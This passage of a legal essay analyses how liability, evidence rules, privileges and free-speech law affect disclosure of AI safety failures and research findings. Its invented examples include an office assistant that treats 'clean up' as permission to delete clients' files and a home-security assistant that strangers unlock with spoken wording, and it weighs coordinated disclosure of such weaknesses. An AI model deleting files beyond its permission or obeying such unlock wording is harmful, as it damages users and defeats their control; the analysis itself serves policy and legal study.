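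Safety research can also help a plaintiff prove that a better design was available. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains that most American courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, and that a stricter test requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative. If a developer had published an experiment in which a confirmation step prevented nearly all unwanted deletions and annoyed few users, the plaintiff could cite that step as the alternative. Lawyers are already alleging that safer designs were available in AI cases. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (McGuireWoods, 2025) describes a complaint alleging that a chatbot's maker had feasible safer options.

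A developer's published safety policy is unlikely to decide a case by itself. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported court decisions and found that complying with a standard almost never settles a case and that breaking one is rarely enough to lose it. They expect courts to treat AI standards mostly as evidence of what was feasible or reasonable. If the developer had promised to test every release for unwanted deletions and then skipped a test, the client could use the broken promise as evidence but would still have to prove negligence.

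Plaintiffs' lawyers would also learn from the report what to request in discovery, such as the January test logs and any messages about delaying the release. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) says that plaintiffs in the ChatGPT product liability cases that a California court coordinated in February 2026 will seek internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). Plaintiffs who already suspect the product can request such records even without a public report.

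Hiding a failure also carries legal risks. Sharkey notes that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn customers about a substantial danger it discovers after the sale. In answering the May client's claim, the developer can point to its April advice about backups. If it had hidden the problem, that client would have a stronger claim and perhaps grounds for punitive damages. But a developer might satisfy the duty with a two-line notice to its customers. The duty does not require the detailed explanation of causes that other AI engineers would find useful.

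### Repairs and Rule 407

American evidence law already gives companies some protection when they make safety improvements after an accident. Under the current wording of *Fed. R. Evid. 407*, when someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, a plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The drafters' notes printed with *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010) explain that a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault, since people learn from accidents they could not have prevented. The drafters put more weight on the policy of encouraging safety improvements, or at least not discouraging them.

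This policy resembles the Sullivan rationale because courts give up some relevant evidence so that fear of liability will not discourage useful conduct. But the useful conduct here is making the repair, not disclosing it.

Despite this protection, a plaintiff may use the repair to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the developer denies it. The developer can avoid the feasibility exception by conceding that a confirmation step was possible. The rule ordinarily prevents the client injured in March from using the April change, but not the client injured in May, because it covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury.

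Most courts distinguish the repair from the investigation that led to it. Codie J. Ross, a lawyer, describes an Indiana case in which a car hit a disabled truck and a passenger in the car suffered severe brain injuries. The appeals court held that the trucking company's review of the accident was not a remedial measure. It adopted the Alaska supreme court's reasoning that an investigation could not have prevented the accident because it can only take place afterward. Goldberg Segalla (2021) cites a federal decision from Illinois holding that Rule 407 does not exclude a party's own analysis of events, even when the analysis leads to repairs. Massachusetts is an exception. According to the state's guide to evidence, a 1988 decision extended the state's version of the rule to the results of an accident investigation.

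Courts also differ on whether letters to customers are admissible. In the LexPlug case, the judges treated "Dear Customer" letters sent after the accident as remedial measures and excluded them. Texas Rule of Evidence 407, by contrast, allows a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect to be admitted to prove the defect. An AI developer with clients in many states cannot know in advance which approach will apply to its emails.

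For the invented incident report, the usual federal approach would produce something like this:

| Passage in the April report | March client | May client |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers saw two deletions in January tests | Can use it to show earlier knowledge | Can use it to show earlier knowledge |
| The assistant took "clean up" as permission to delete | Can probably use it to prove the cause | Can probably use it to prove the cause |
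| The developer added a confirmation step | Cannot use it to prove fault or a defect | Can use it, because the change came before the loss |
| Clients should keep backups | Cannot use it to prove that an earlier warning was necessary | Can use it, but it may help the developer show that it gave a warning |

AI companies often update their models, and an update made for reasons other than safety may happen to prevent an accident. *Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) shows that federal courts disagree about whether such changes are admissible as evidence. An appeals court excluded evidence of a new warning label on a cold-therapy device because the company's motive for changing it was irrelevant. In a hernia mesh case, an Ohio federal judge required some causal connection between the injury and the later measure, since otherwise the rule could exclude a change made ten years after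 the injury. Evidence of a routine model update that happened to reduce deletions would be inadmissible under the first decision but perhaps not under the second.

Most courts therefore give the developer more protection for fixing the assistant than for explaining why it needed fixing. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise the developer to repair the assistant, warn clients briefly and publish nothing else.

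### Speech as evidence

The unanimous decision in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1993) makes it very difficult for the developer to argue that using its report against it punishes it for speaking. Todd Mitchell had urged a group to attack a boy because of his race, and Wisconsin law allowed a longer sentence for an attacker who chose a victim because of race. Mitchell objected that people would be afraid to speak if prosecutors could use their earlier remarks to prove their motives.

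The justices held that the First Amendment allows prosecutors to use a defendant's earlier statements to prove motive, intent or the elements of a crime, subject to the usual rules on relevance and reliability. They called the supposed chilling effect too speculative, because it assumed that people would suppress their bigoted opinions for fear that prosecutors would quote them if they later committed a serious crime.

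A developer can more convincingly predict that its incident report will be used against it, because by the time it writes the report, the accident has happened, clients have been harmed, and its lawyers can guess which sentences a plaintiff will quote. But the legal distinction between the failure and the report still applies. A court that makes the developer pay for deleted files is imposing liability for the deletion, and the report is only evidence of it.

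### The privilege for self-criticism

Some judges have tried to protect candid internal reviews by recognising a privilege for self-critical analysis, which lets an organisation withhold certain documents in discovery. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (1970), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. After Frank Bredice died in a hospital in 1966, the plaintiff in a malpractice suit asked for the minutes of staff meetings about his death. The hospital's accrediting body required doctors to review deaths and errors, and the doctors understood that these discussions were confidential.

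Judge Corcoran refused the request. He reasoned that doctors would stop criticising one another constructively if a patient's lawyer could use their suggestions in court, and that future patients would suffer. He called the privilege "qualified", so a plaintiff could overcome it by showing extraordinary circumstances. A later decision in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995) compared the privilege to Rule 407 because both rest on the same public policy. Corcoran's reasoning resembles Brennan's in Sullivan and has a similar weakness. He had heard one doctor testify, but he cited no evidence that discovery had ended such meetings anywhere.

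The Supreme Court was more sceptical in *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990). The university had denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, who complained of discrimination based on race, sex and national origin. When the federal commission investigating her complaint asked for confidential evaluations of Tung and five male colleagues, the university warned that disclosure would make academics less candid. The justices unanimously refused to create a privilege for the evaluations, because Congress had given the commission broad access to evidence without exempting universities and because any proof of discrimination was likely to be in those files.

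The university also lost its First Amendment argument. Justice Harry Blackmun considered the harm to academic freedom remote and speculative. He acknowledged that some evaluators might become less frank, but said others might support their criticisms with specific examples to avoid accusations of bias. An AI engineer who expects a court to read an incident analysis might likewise write less or check the logs more carefully. Blackmun added that balancing such interests is mainly a job for legislatures. Some legislatures have since barred particular safety reports from evidence.

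Two years later the Ninth Circuit rejected the privilege for routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship, injured his back after slipping on the deck. He blamed oil from a leaking roller chock, a fitting that guides mooring lines. The company withheld most of the ship's safety committee minutes, and a jury found it not negligent. The appeals court ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes.

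The judges doubted that companies would stop reviewing safety because a plaintiff might see the results, since reviews help companies avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. Car makers had kept testing their vehicles even after an internal memorandum about costs exposed Ford to large punitive damages. The judges also worried that injured people would lose evidence, because minutes of these reviews can show whether a company knew about a hazard, how serious it thought the hazard was and whether it sent anyone to fix it. Their evidence shows more about whether companies conduct reviews than about how frankly employees write them.

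The Ninth Circuit treated investigations after an accident differently, because a company that has just injured someone has more reason to fear a candid analysis. Allison Burroughs, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, relied on that distinction in *In re Block Island Fishing* (2018), which arose from a collision between a lobster boat and a tanker. She let the tanker's owner withhold the evaluative parts of its internal review but made it disclose the facts. She acknowledged that the privilege was not clearly established anywhere.

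By analogy, an AI developer's pre-release tests of its assistant would be discoverable under *Dowling*, but its engineers' opinions about the March deletions might be privileged in a court that agreed with Burroughs. Government investigators may be able to obtain both. Kaiser claimed a similar privilege when a federal mine safety agency sought its documents, but according to the Fifth Circuit, the trial court refused it for certain documents written before the accident.

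Under both *Dowling* and *Block Island*, the privilege covers only documents that the company has kept confidential. A developer that posts its analysis online therefore cannot claim the privilege, but one that keeps the analysis in a restricted folder could at least argue that it applies. The privilege may make engineers more candid with one another, but also give the company another reason not to share what they learned.

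### Investigations run by lawyers

A developer can protect more of an investigation, though not all of it, by asking lawyers to run it. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), a company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about suspicious payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the replies. The Supreme Court protected the replies because employees had written them so that the company could get legal advice, but it did not protect the underlying facts. A plaintiff could therefore ask a developer's engineer what happened in the January tests, but not what the engineer told the company's lawyer about them.

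Copying a lawyer into an engineering discussion does not make it a request for legal advice. Foley & Lardner's *Privileges Can Help Manufacturers in Product Liability Litigation, but Beware* warns that no combination of privileges will protect all of a manufacturer's product safety information. The related work product rule covers documents that a party prepares because of litigation. In *Bredice*, it protected the hospital's reports to its insurer after the suit began. But in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, prepared under a law firm's supervision, because the bank would have needed a similar report for ordinary business reasons.

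These rules encourage a developer to keep its most candid analysis within a small group. If it publishes the analysis, it waives the privilege over what it published and may face a dispute over related documents. If it circulates the analysis widely among its engineers, a plaintiff can argue that the analysis was really meant to improve the product.

### Nike and the fear of public debate

*Nike, Inc. v. Kasky* (2003) offers the best support for extending First Amendment protection to what companies say about themselves. In the late 1990s, critics accused Nike of mistreating and underpaying workers in foreign factories. Nike replied in press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a California resident who claimed no personal harm, sued on behalf of the public under state laws against false advertising and unfair competition.

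California's highest court called Nike's statements commercial speech because Nike was a business addressing potential customers and had made factual claims about its own operations to sell its products. Since the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, an honest mistake could make Nike liable. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the constitutional question.

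Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Sandra Day O'Connor, dissented from the dismissal and thought Nike would probably have won. He argued that the documents mixed commercial speech with a contribution to public debate. A large company might make a general claim about working conditions and be liable because of exceptions it did not know about, while its critics could speak with much less care. Nike told the justices that because of the lawsuit it had not released its annual corporate responsibility report and had declined dozens of invitations to speak. Nobody contradicted this, although Nike had an interest in calling the effect serious. After settling the suit in 2003, the company published another report in 2005, listing more than 700 factories.

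An AI developer could face the same imbalance. Suppose it answers critics by reporting that its assistant deleted files without permission in 0.1% of tasks, but it miscounted and the true rate was 1%. The developer could be liable for false advertising even without proof that it was careless. If the developer is a public figure, the actual malice test would protect an outside evaluator that overstated the rate through an equally honest mistake.

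Justice John Paul Stevens, who supported the dismissal, agreed that the questions were difficult but gave more weight to protecting buyers from factual misstatements, an interest he described as "of the highest order". He also left open whether courts should presume that a company knows the truth about itself. That presumption is plausible for the deletion rate, since the developer has the logs and its customers do not. The premise that honest error is inevitable is therefore weaker for a company describing its own product than for an outsider studying it.

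In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Supreme Court gave another reason for treating commercial speech differently, which is that advertising is hard to chill because businesses need it to make a profit. This is a good reason to hold a developer responsible for promising that its assistant never deletes files without permission. It does not apply well to an incident report, which is more likely to drive customers away than attract them. A court might not classify such a report as commercial speech, especially if the developer wrote it for engineers and did not promote anything in it.

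Part of Breyer's objection also no longer applies. He was particularly concerned about ideological plaintiffs who had suffered no harm, but in 2004 California's voters required private plaintiffs under these laws to have lost money or property. A client that bought the assistant because of a false promise would still meet that requirement.

Adopting Breyer's view would mostly help developers defend reassuring statements that turned out to be wrong. It would not stop the March client from using an accurate incident report to prove negligence. Developers could then reassure the public at less legal risk, but admitting a failure would be as risky as before.

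### Reports that the government requires

A developer subject to a reporting requirement cannot lawfully stay silent, so the constitutional question is whether the government may compel the report. The most permissive test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and did not unduly burden the lawyer.

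In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the justices refused to apply this test to a California law that required licensed pregnancy centres to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. They refused because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The majority said it was not questioning traditional health and safety warnings or uncontroversial factual disclosures about commercial products.

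In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that parts of a California transparency law probably violated the First Amendment. These provisions required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that this made companies give opinions on contested political subjects instead of just describing a product for sale.

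A requirement to report how many clients lost files, on what dates and after which software update would fit *Zauderer* fairly well. A requirement to explain whether a model is politically biased would be more like the law in *X Corp.* An estimate of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe is harder to classify, because it concerns the developer's own product but experts may disagree sharply about it.

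Requiring a company to investigate or report a failure also does not guarantee candour. In *Block Island*, the lobster boat's owner argued that the tanker company needed no privilege because the law already required it to investigate accidents. Burroughs replied that a company can complete a required review without being thorough or frank. An AI developer that must report the March deletions could likewise give the date and the number of clients but leave out its engineers' suspicion that the same fault affects other products.

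## Court decisions on readers who do harm with published findings

A safety disclosure can injure people it does not criticise. A pharmacist may trust a mistaken rating and give a patient the wrong dose, or a burglar may learn from an accurate article how to defeat a lock. The injured person is usually a private individual who did nothing wrong, and a published reply would not undo the injury. In such cases, the argument for protecting the author depends on how useful the information is to everyone else and how much of it the threat of damages would suppress.

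### A reader relies on a mistaken finding

Suppose an evaluator reports that a pharmacy chatbot gave no dangerous advice in 500 test conversations, but the evaluator's script had skipped every conversation about children's doses. A pharmacy relies on the report, and the chatbot's advice poisons a child.

The evaluator would probably cite the Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued the American publisher, alleging that the book was misleading about the deadliest species.

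The plaintiffs first argued that the book was a defective product, which would have made the publisher liable even if it had been careful. The judges replied that product liability law is about tangible things, and that liability without fault "could seriously inhibit those who wish to share thoughts and theories". The Supreme Court had made the same argument about libel in *Gertz v. Robert Welch*.

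The plaintiffs had a stronger argument when they compared the guide to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. The Ninth Circuit replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. A written report on the pharmacy chatbot is more like the book, while a safety score that a hospital's computer reads automatically and uses to decide whether the chatbot may answer is closer to the chart.

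The plaintiffs also alleged negligence, and the judges held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books. But this publisher had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited them. An evaluator that runs its own tests and writes its own report is more like the guide's authors, whose liability the court did not decide. Some of the cases the judges cited go further. One court refused to hold Planned Parenthood liable for a misstatement in a pamphlet on contraception, and another rejected claims against a truck association over products that manufacturers built to its published standards.

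The evaluator's opponents would rely on the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969). The plaintiff bought shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval and slipped on her kitchen floor the same day. Hearst, which published the magazine, told readers it had satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. She alleged that Hearst took money for the use of the seal and had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The court held that a company that endorses a product for profit, to encourage people to buy it, must take ordinary care. The court decided only whether she could sue, and nobody had yet proved the shoes defective.

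Hearst argued that calling the shoes good was an opinion. The court disagreed because Hearst had presented itself as an independent examiner with special knowledge. In *ONY*, by contrast, a company could not sue over a scientific conclusion that hurt its sales. An expert may therefore be protected from a suit by a company they criticise but still face one from a consumer who relied on the same kind of judgment.

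The California Court of Appeal refused to hold Hearst liable without fault. It reasoned that an endorser examines samples and should not have to pay for one pair of shoes with a manufacturing defect. An AI evaluator similarly tests one version of a model, which the developer may change a week later. If the evaluator named the version and the test date, a reader would have a harder time arguing that it was reasonable to rely on the rating for a later version.

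*Hanberry* applied the general rule of negligent misrepresentation. The court quoted section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, which says that a person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical harm when someone reasonably relies on it. The rule also protects third parties if the speaker should expect that reliance to endanger them, so the poisoned child could sue even though only the pharmacist read the report.

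The California Supreme Court applied related reasoning in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*. School officials had warmly recommended a former employee without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him, and a student at his next school alleged that he had assaulted her. The court allowed her to sue over the misleading praise, though not over silence alone. An evaluator that praised the pharmacy chatbot while omitting known failures would face a similar claim.

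Courts are more cautious when the loss is only financial, for example if a pharmacy chain has to pay for a replacement chatbot. A decision on accountants, reprinted in the law school casebook extract *Economic Harm*, describes three tests. The broadest lets anyone sue if the accountant could have foreseen their reliance. For a free online rating, that might include every customer. The near-privity test requires a relationship close to a contract. The third, from section 552 of the *Restatement*, covers a limited group whom the speaker meant to guide.

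A published safety rating can therefore resemble the mushroom guide in *Winter* or the magazine's seal in *Hanberry*. A university group that posts its results free, explains their limits and takes no money from developers has a good argument for the protection in *Winter*. A firm that charges developers for a "certified safe" badge and lets them print it on their packaging is in almost the same position as Hearst, the magazine's publisher. A non-profit whose rating a developer quotes in advertisements without permission falls between the two, though it has not sold its endorsement. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), a California appeals court refused to extend *Hanberry* to a magazine that had carried an advertisement for tampons but had not endorsed them.

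Most of these claims arise from assurances that something is safe. A false assurance is more likely to lead to physical injury than a false alarm, though a false alarm can also cause harm, for instance if a patient stops using a tool that works. An evaluator that fears such suits can certify less and still publish the failures it finds.

### A reader misuses an accurate finding

In the invented home-security case, a burglar gets into a house by using wording that a researcher published. The householder sues the researcher, whose finding was accurate.

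The householder could not succeed by calling the article incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy only if it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. An article about a faulty lock does not advocate burglary. But the test suits a speaker in front of an angry crowd better than a technical article that a burglar might use months later.

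In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987), a fourteen-year-old boy died after trying a dangerous sexual practice he had read about in a magazine article. The article had warned readers of the danger at least ten times. A jury awarded his mother and the friend who found him a total of $182,000, but the Fifth Circuit reversed. It doubted that *Brandenburg*'s incitement test suited a magazine article. Relying on *Sullivan*, it held that a state could not award damages for the article if it could not make publishing it a crime, and that negligence could not support liability for incitement. Edith Jones, one of the three judges, agreed with the result only because the plaintiffs had not appealed the dismissal of their negligence and other claims.

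The plaintiffs in *Herceg* also complained that the article was too detailed. The majority answered that anyone who understood what the practice was would roughly know how to do it. Similarly, even a vague description of some weaknesses in AI systems probably reveals how to exploit them. Leaving out details protects people only when the details are hard to work out.

*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) had the opposite outcome. James Perry had followed *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers, when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. According to the trial court's *Amended Memorandum Opinion*, Perry had ordered the book from a catalogue, and the publisher, Paladin, had no other contact with him and no specific knowledge of his plans. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended criminals to use the book. The Fourth Circuit allowed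 the victims' relatives to sue for aiding and abetting murder, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported.

The publisher's intent was crucial to the result in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. In the extracts that Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013) reprint, the judges accepted that the First Amendment may prevent liability when a publisher merely foresaw or knew that someone could misuse its information, because people would otherwise withhold innocent and useful speech. They refused to extend that protection to a publisher whose purpose was to help criminals. A researcher who publishes a weakness so that the developer will fix it has the opposite purpose.

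Prosecutors have accepted a similar distinction for security flaws. *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 law review article by Volokh, describes the case of Bret McDanel, who was convicted under a computer crime law for revealing a flaw. In 2003 the government asked the appeals court to reverse the conviction because it had not proved that McDanel meant to help intruders rather than urge the company to fix the problem. By then McDanel had served a prison sentence, so other researchers had reason to worry even though the government later adopted a narrower reading of the law.

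Knowing about a particular reader's plans can have the same effect as intent. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) quotes a decision about a man named Arthur, who taught a government informant to defend a house with explosives after the informant said he expected federal agents to return. The majority upheld a law against giving such lessons to someone the teacher knows is planning a violent crime. It noted that the law would apparently not apply to an author who published to a broad audience and learned only later of a reader's criminal plan. Judge Roger Gregory, dissenting, feared that a professor who had received a threatening letter might cancel a lecture on combustion. By analogy, the lock researcher takes a much greater risk by emailing the wording to a man who mentions his neighbour's house than by posting it online.

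Foreseeability matters less than it might seem. Any researcher who publishes a way to defeat a lock can foresee that a burglar may read it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had aided it by failing to remove the Islamic State's accounts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding a wrong requires conscious and culpable participation in it. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) quotes the Court's objection that the relatives had alleged mostly "passive nonfeasance". The lock researcher acted by publishing, but had no more connection with the burglar than the companies had with the attacker. However, *Taamneh* interpreted an anti-terrorism statute, and a negligence claim does not require proof of participation.

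A speaker can still be negligent for encouraging a foreseeable danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's highest court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered teenagers a prize for reaching a travelling disc jockey first. Two of them caused a fatal crash while racing to find him. Later courts have treated the case as exceptional. But an evaluator that offered $1,000 to the first person to open a real customer's door would have a similar problem, because it would be organising the dangerous activity as well as describing it.

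How detailed a publication is affects its usefulness to a criminal and what a jury may infer about its purpose. The step-by-step instructions in *Hit Man* were evidence that Paladin wanted to help killers. Detail is weaker evidence of such intent in security research, because engineers need it to reproduce a result.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the hacker magazine *2600* had posted a program for decrypting DVDs and links to other copies. The Second Circuit agreed that computer code is speech but upheld an order against the program and the links. It reasoned that Congress had banned such programs because of what they do in a computer, regardless of the ideas they convey. Volokh points out that a description of an algorithm in ordinary language is different, since it is dangerous only because people can understand it. The wording that opens the home-security lock is hard to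 classify, because it is plain English but also operates the machine. *Corley* would still be an imperfect precedent for the householder, who is suing for negligence and has no statute that bans publishing the words.

### Three ways to publish the same weakness

Volokh would not make liability depend on intent, because juries may guess wrongly about an author's motives and a text is equally useful to a criminal whatever its author intended. After the lawsuit took *Hit Man* off the market, several people posted copies online, many apparently to protest censorship, which made the book easier to get.

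He would instead remove First Amendment protection in three situations: when the speaker tells a few people, knowing they are likely to use the information for a crime; when the information has virtually no lawful use, as with someone's password; and when the information could help someone do extraordinary harm, such as a biological attack. He was confident about the first and tentative about the other two. Under his approach, publishing the flaw in the home-security assistant would normally be lawful, but publishing a way to get instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot might not be.

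The lock researcher can reduce the danger by telling the developer privately, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Suppose the assistant controls locks in 200,000 homes, and publishing the exact wording leads to one burglary for every 10,000 homes still running the faulty software. Publishing at once would lead to 20 burglaries. If the researcher waits until 95% of homes have the update, only 10,000 remain vulnerable and the expected number of burglaries falls to one.

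| Version | Public benefit | Likely harm | Researcher's legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General finding:* strangers opened the door in 30 of 100 trials; no wording | Householders can switch off voice unlocking, but outsiders cannot easily check the result | Low, unless the wording is easy to guess | Very low for burglaries; the developer might sue for defamation |
| *Finding after private notice:* cause and test results, published after the update | Other engineers can look for the same fault, and most homes are already safe | At most about one burglary in the example | Low; waiting is evidence of care and of a good purpose |
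| *Full operational detail:* exact wording, published immediately | Anyone can verify it, and the developer is under strong pressure to act | About 20 burglaries in the example | Highest; intent to help burglars would be hard to prove, but a negligence claim could be expensive to defend |

These figures assume that burglars do not already know the wording. If they do, waiting to publish leaves householders exposed and unaware that they should use an ordinary key. Some of the computer security specialists Volokh cites argued that publicity forces companies to fix flaws and lets users protect themselves, while another, Scott Culp of Microsoft, thought that detailed publication did more harm than good. A general warning on the first day, followed by the details after the repair, gives much of the benefit of both approaches.

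Coordinated disclosure can work less well for AI than for conventional software. A developer may be unable to remove a weakness from a model completely, and wording that works on one model may also work on a competitor's. The researcher may then have to notify several companies and set a deadline so that the slowest cannot delay publication indefinitely. No general rule makes private notice a defence to a negligence suit, but a dated warning would show that the developer knew about the fault. If the developer ignored it, the householder would have a stronger claim against the developer than against the researcher.

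Volokh also explains why ordinary damages deter some authors more than others. A researcher whose article prevents a thousand burglaries collects nothing from the people it protected, but might have to pay for the one burglary it made possible. A careful researcher with savings may therefore publish too little, while an anonymous student with no money has little reason to worry about damages and may publish everything.

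### A report exposes a bystander

A report can also harm someone by including that person's information. If a clinic's chatbot reveals a real patient's name and diagnosis during a test, and the researcher publishes the transcript to prove the leak, the patient could sue for public disclosure of private facts. This claim covers true information if publishing it would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the public has no legitimate interest in it. The researcher could not defeat the claim by proving that they were honest and accurate.

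The First Amendment limits such suits. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed a rape victim's name, which it found in a police report. The Supreme Court reversed an award of damages and held that a state may punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information only when the punishment serves an interest of the highest order. The researcher could rely on this decision, but the clinic might argue that the test was unauthorised. The public also has a much stronger interest in knowing about the leak than in knowing the patient's name.

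Some courts have allowed crime witnesses to sue newspapers that identified them while the criminal was still free, even though the newspapers did not mean to help the criminal. Volokh objects that naming a witness can bring forward people who know whether the witness is reliable. That argument has little force for a patient named in a transcript of a leak, since engineers can confirm the leak with the name removed, and a regulator can inspect the original in private. It is also sensible to redact a transcript that contains a password or identifies a business whose server is still unprotected.

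A bystander who sues for negligence may have difficulty holding an author responsible for what a reader does. The consultancy McKinsey prepared a report for the Saudi government that identified Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident living in Montreal, as influential. A federal appeals court rejected his negligence claim, as described in The Volokh Conspiracy's *2d Cir.: Identifying Dissident for Saudi Government Isn't Negligent*.

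If an incident report wrongly blames a bystander, such as a small accounting firm, for a data leak, the firm can sue for defamation as a private figure. An honest but careless mistake about the firm could therefore cost the author more than the same mistake about a famous developer.

### AI outputs and reports about them

AI companies could also use *Sullivan* and *Winter* to defend what their chatbots tell users. One tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Tone, of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, argues that courts should accept this defence for most chatbot advice. In Tone's view, damages would chill a developer even more than a newspaper, because a developer cannot review every output, whereas an editor can read every sentence before it appears. The developer might respond by blocking whole subjects, such as medicine or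 home repair. Tone compares a user who gets bad advice from a chatbot to the readers of the mushroom guide, or to someone who takes a stranger's advice.

The comparison with *Winter* is imperfect because the publisher of the mushroom guide only distributed somebody else's book, whereas a developer trains and sells the system that composes the advice and can study its errors across many conversations. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Tone concedes that it is harder to protect a chatbot that coaches a particular user through a crime, and would leave the actions of AI agents to ordinary injury law.

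Courts will have to decide how to treat reports about AI outputs separately from how they treat the outputs themselves. A patient who sues the pharmacy chatbot's maker over a dangerous dose objects to the output, but if the maker sues the university group that counted such doses, it objects to what people wrote. A court could treat the chatbot as an ordinary product and still give the group's report full First Amendment protection. A ruling that outputs are protected speech would not settle whether the lock researcher is liable to the householder.

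Protecting outputs would help developers disclose some of their own failures. If patients could no longer sue over the chatbot's advice, its maker could safely publish an incident report about dangerous doses, but those patients would go uncompensated. The protection would not help the developer of the office assistant, because its clients are suing over deleted files.

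## Economic models of liability and disclosure

Court decisions determine how much a critic or a developer may have to pay. Either will stay silent because of that threat only if they think it outweighs what they would gain by publishing. Economists and legal scholars have modelled the choice of whether to publish for people who criticise others and for companies that know, or could find out, something bad about themselves. Their conclusions often depend on a few assumptions, and some reverse when an assumption fails.

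### Why uncertainty silences accurate speakers

If trials were free and courts never made mistakes, a law against false statements would deter only false statements. *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978) traced the chilling effect to the uncertainty of litigation. Brennan argued in *Sullivan* that this uncertainty may keep even accurate critics quiet. Courts can wrongly punish protected speech or wrongly excuse speech that deserves punishment. Schauer argued that because free speech has special value, judges should choose rules that make wrongful punishment rarer, even if a larger amount of harmful speech then goes unpunished. The requirement to prove actual malice is such a rule.

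The evidence for the actual malice rule in particular is thin. Few people doubt that some legal threats silence some speakers. But justifying actual malice over negligence requires knowing how many true statements people withhold under a negligence rule, how many of those they would publish under actual malice, and how many more falsehoods they would publish as well. A cap on damages might protect as much true speech while still giving injured people some compensation. Cass observes in *Principle and Interest in Libel Law After New York Times* that people who debate the First Amendment rarely put dollar values on costs and benefits and argue from principle instead.

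Fear of the law may also be only part of the explanation. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, discusses the limits of deterrence theories and proposes a theory based on social conformity. If Penney is right, an AI researcher might withhold a finding because colleagues would disapprove of publishing it, and a lower risk of damages would change little. The calculations below omit that motive.

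### A critic's calculation

Suppose an outside researcher has accurate evidence that a developer's AI model fails badly, and expects the developer to sue if the evidence is published. The researcher estimates a 5% chance of losing and paying $20 million in damages, so expected damages are $1 million. The defence would cost another $0.5 million whatever the outcome. Publishing would therefore cost $1.5 million on average but bring in only $0.2 million in grants and new clients, so the researcher stays silent.

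If the developer must prove actual malice, the researcher's chance of losing might fall to 0.5% and the expected damages to $0.1 million. Including defence costs, the expected cost of publishing is still $0.6 million, three times what the researcher would gain. The researcher publishes only if the defence also becomes much cheaper, perhaps because an anti-SLAPP law ends the suit early.

| Chance of losing | Defence costs $0.5m | Defence costs $0.05m |
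|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.5m: silent | $1.05m: silent |
| 0.5% (actual malice rule) | $0.6m: silent | $0.15m: publishes |

Neither reform is enough by itself here if the developer is certain to sue. If the researcher thinks the chance of a suit is below one in three, the actual malice rule is enough even with the expensive defence, because a third of $0.6 million is $0.2 million. Without the rule, the chance would have to be below about 13%.

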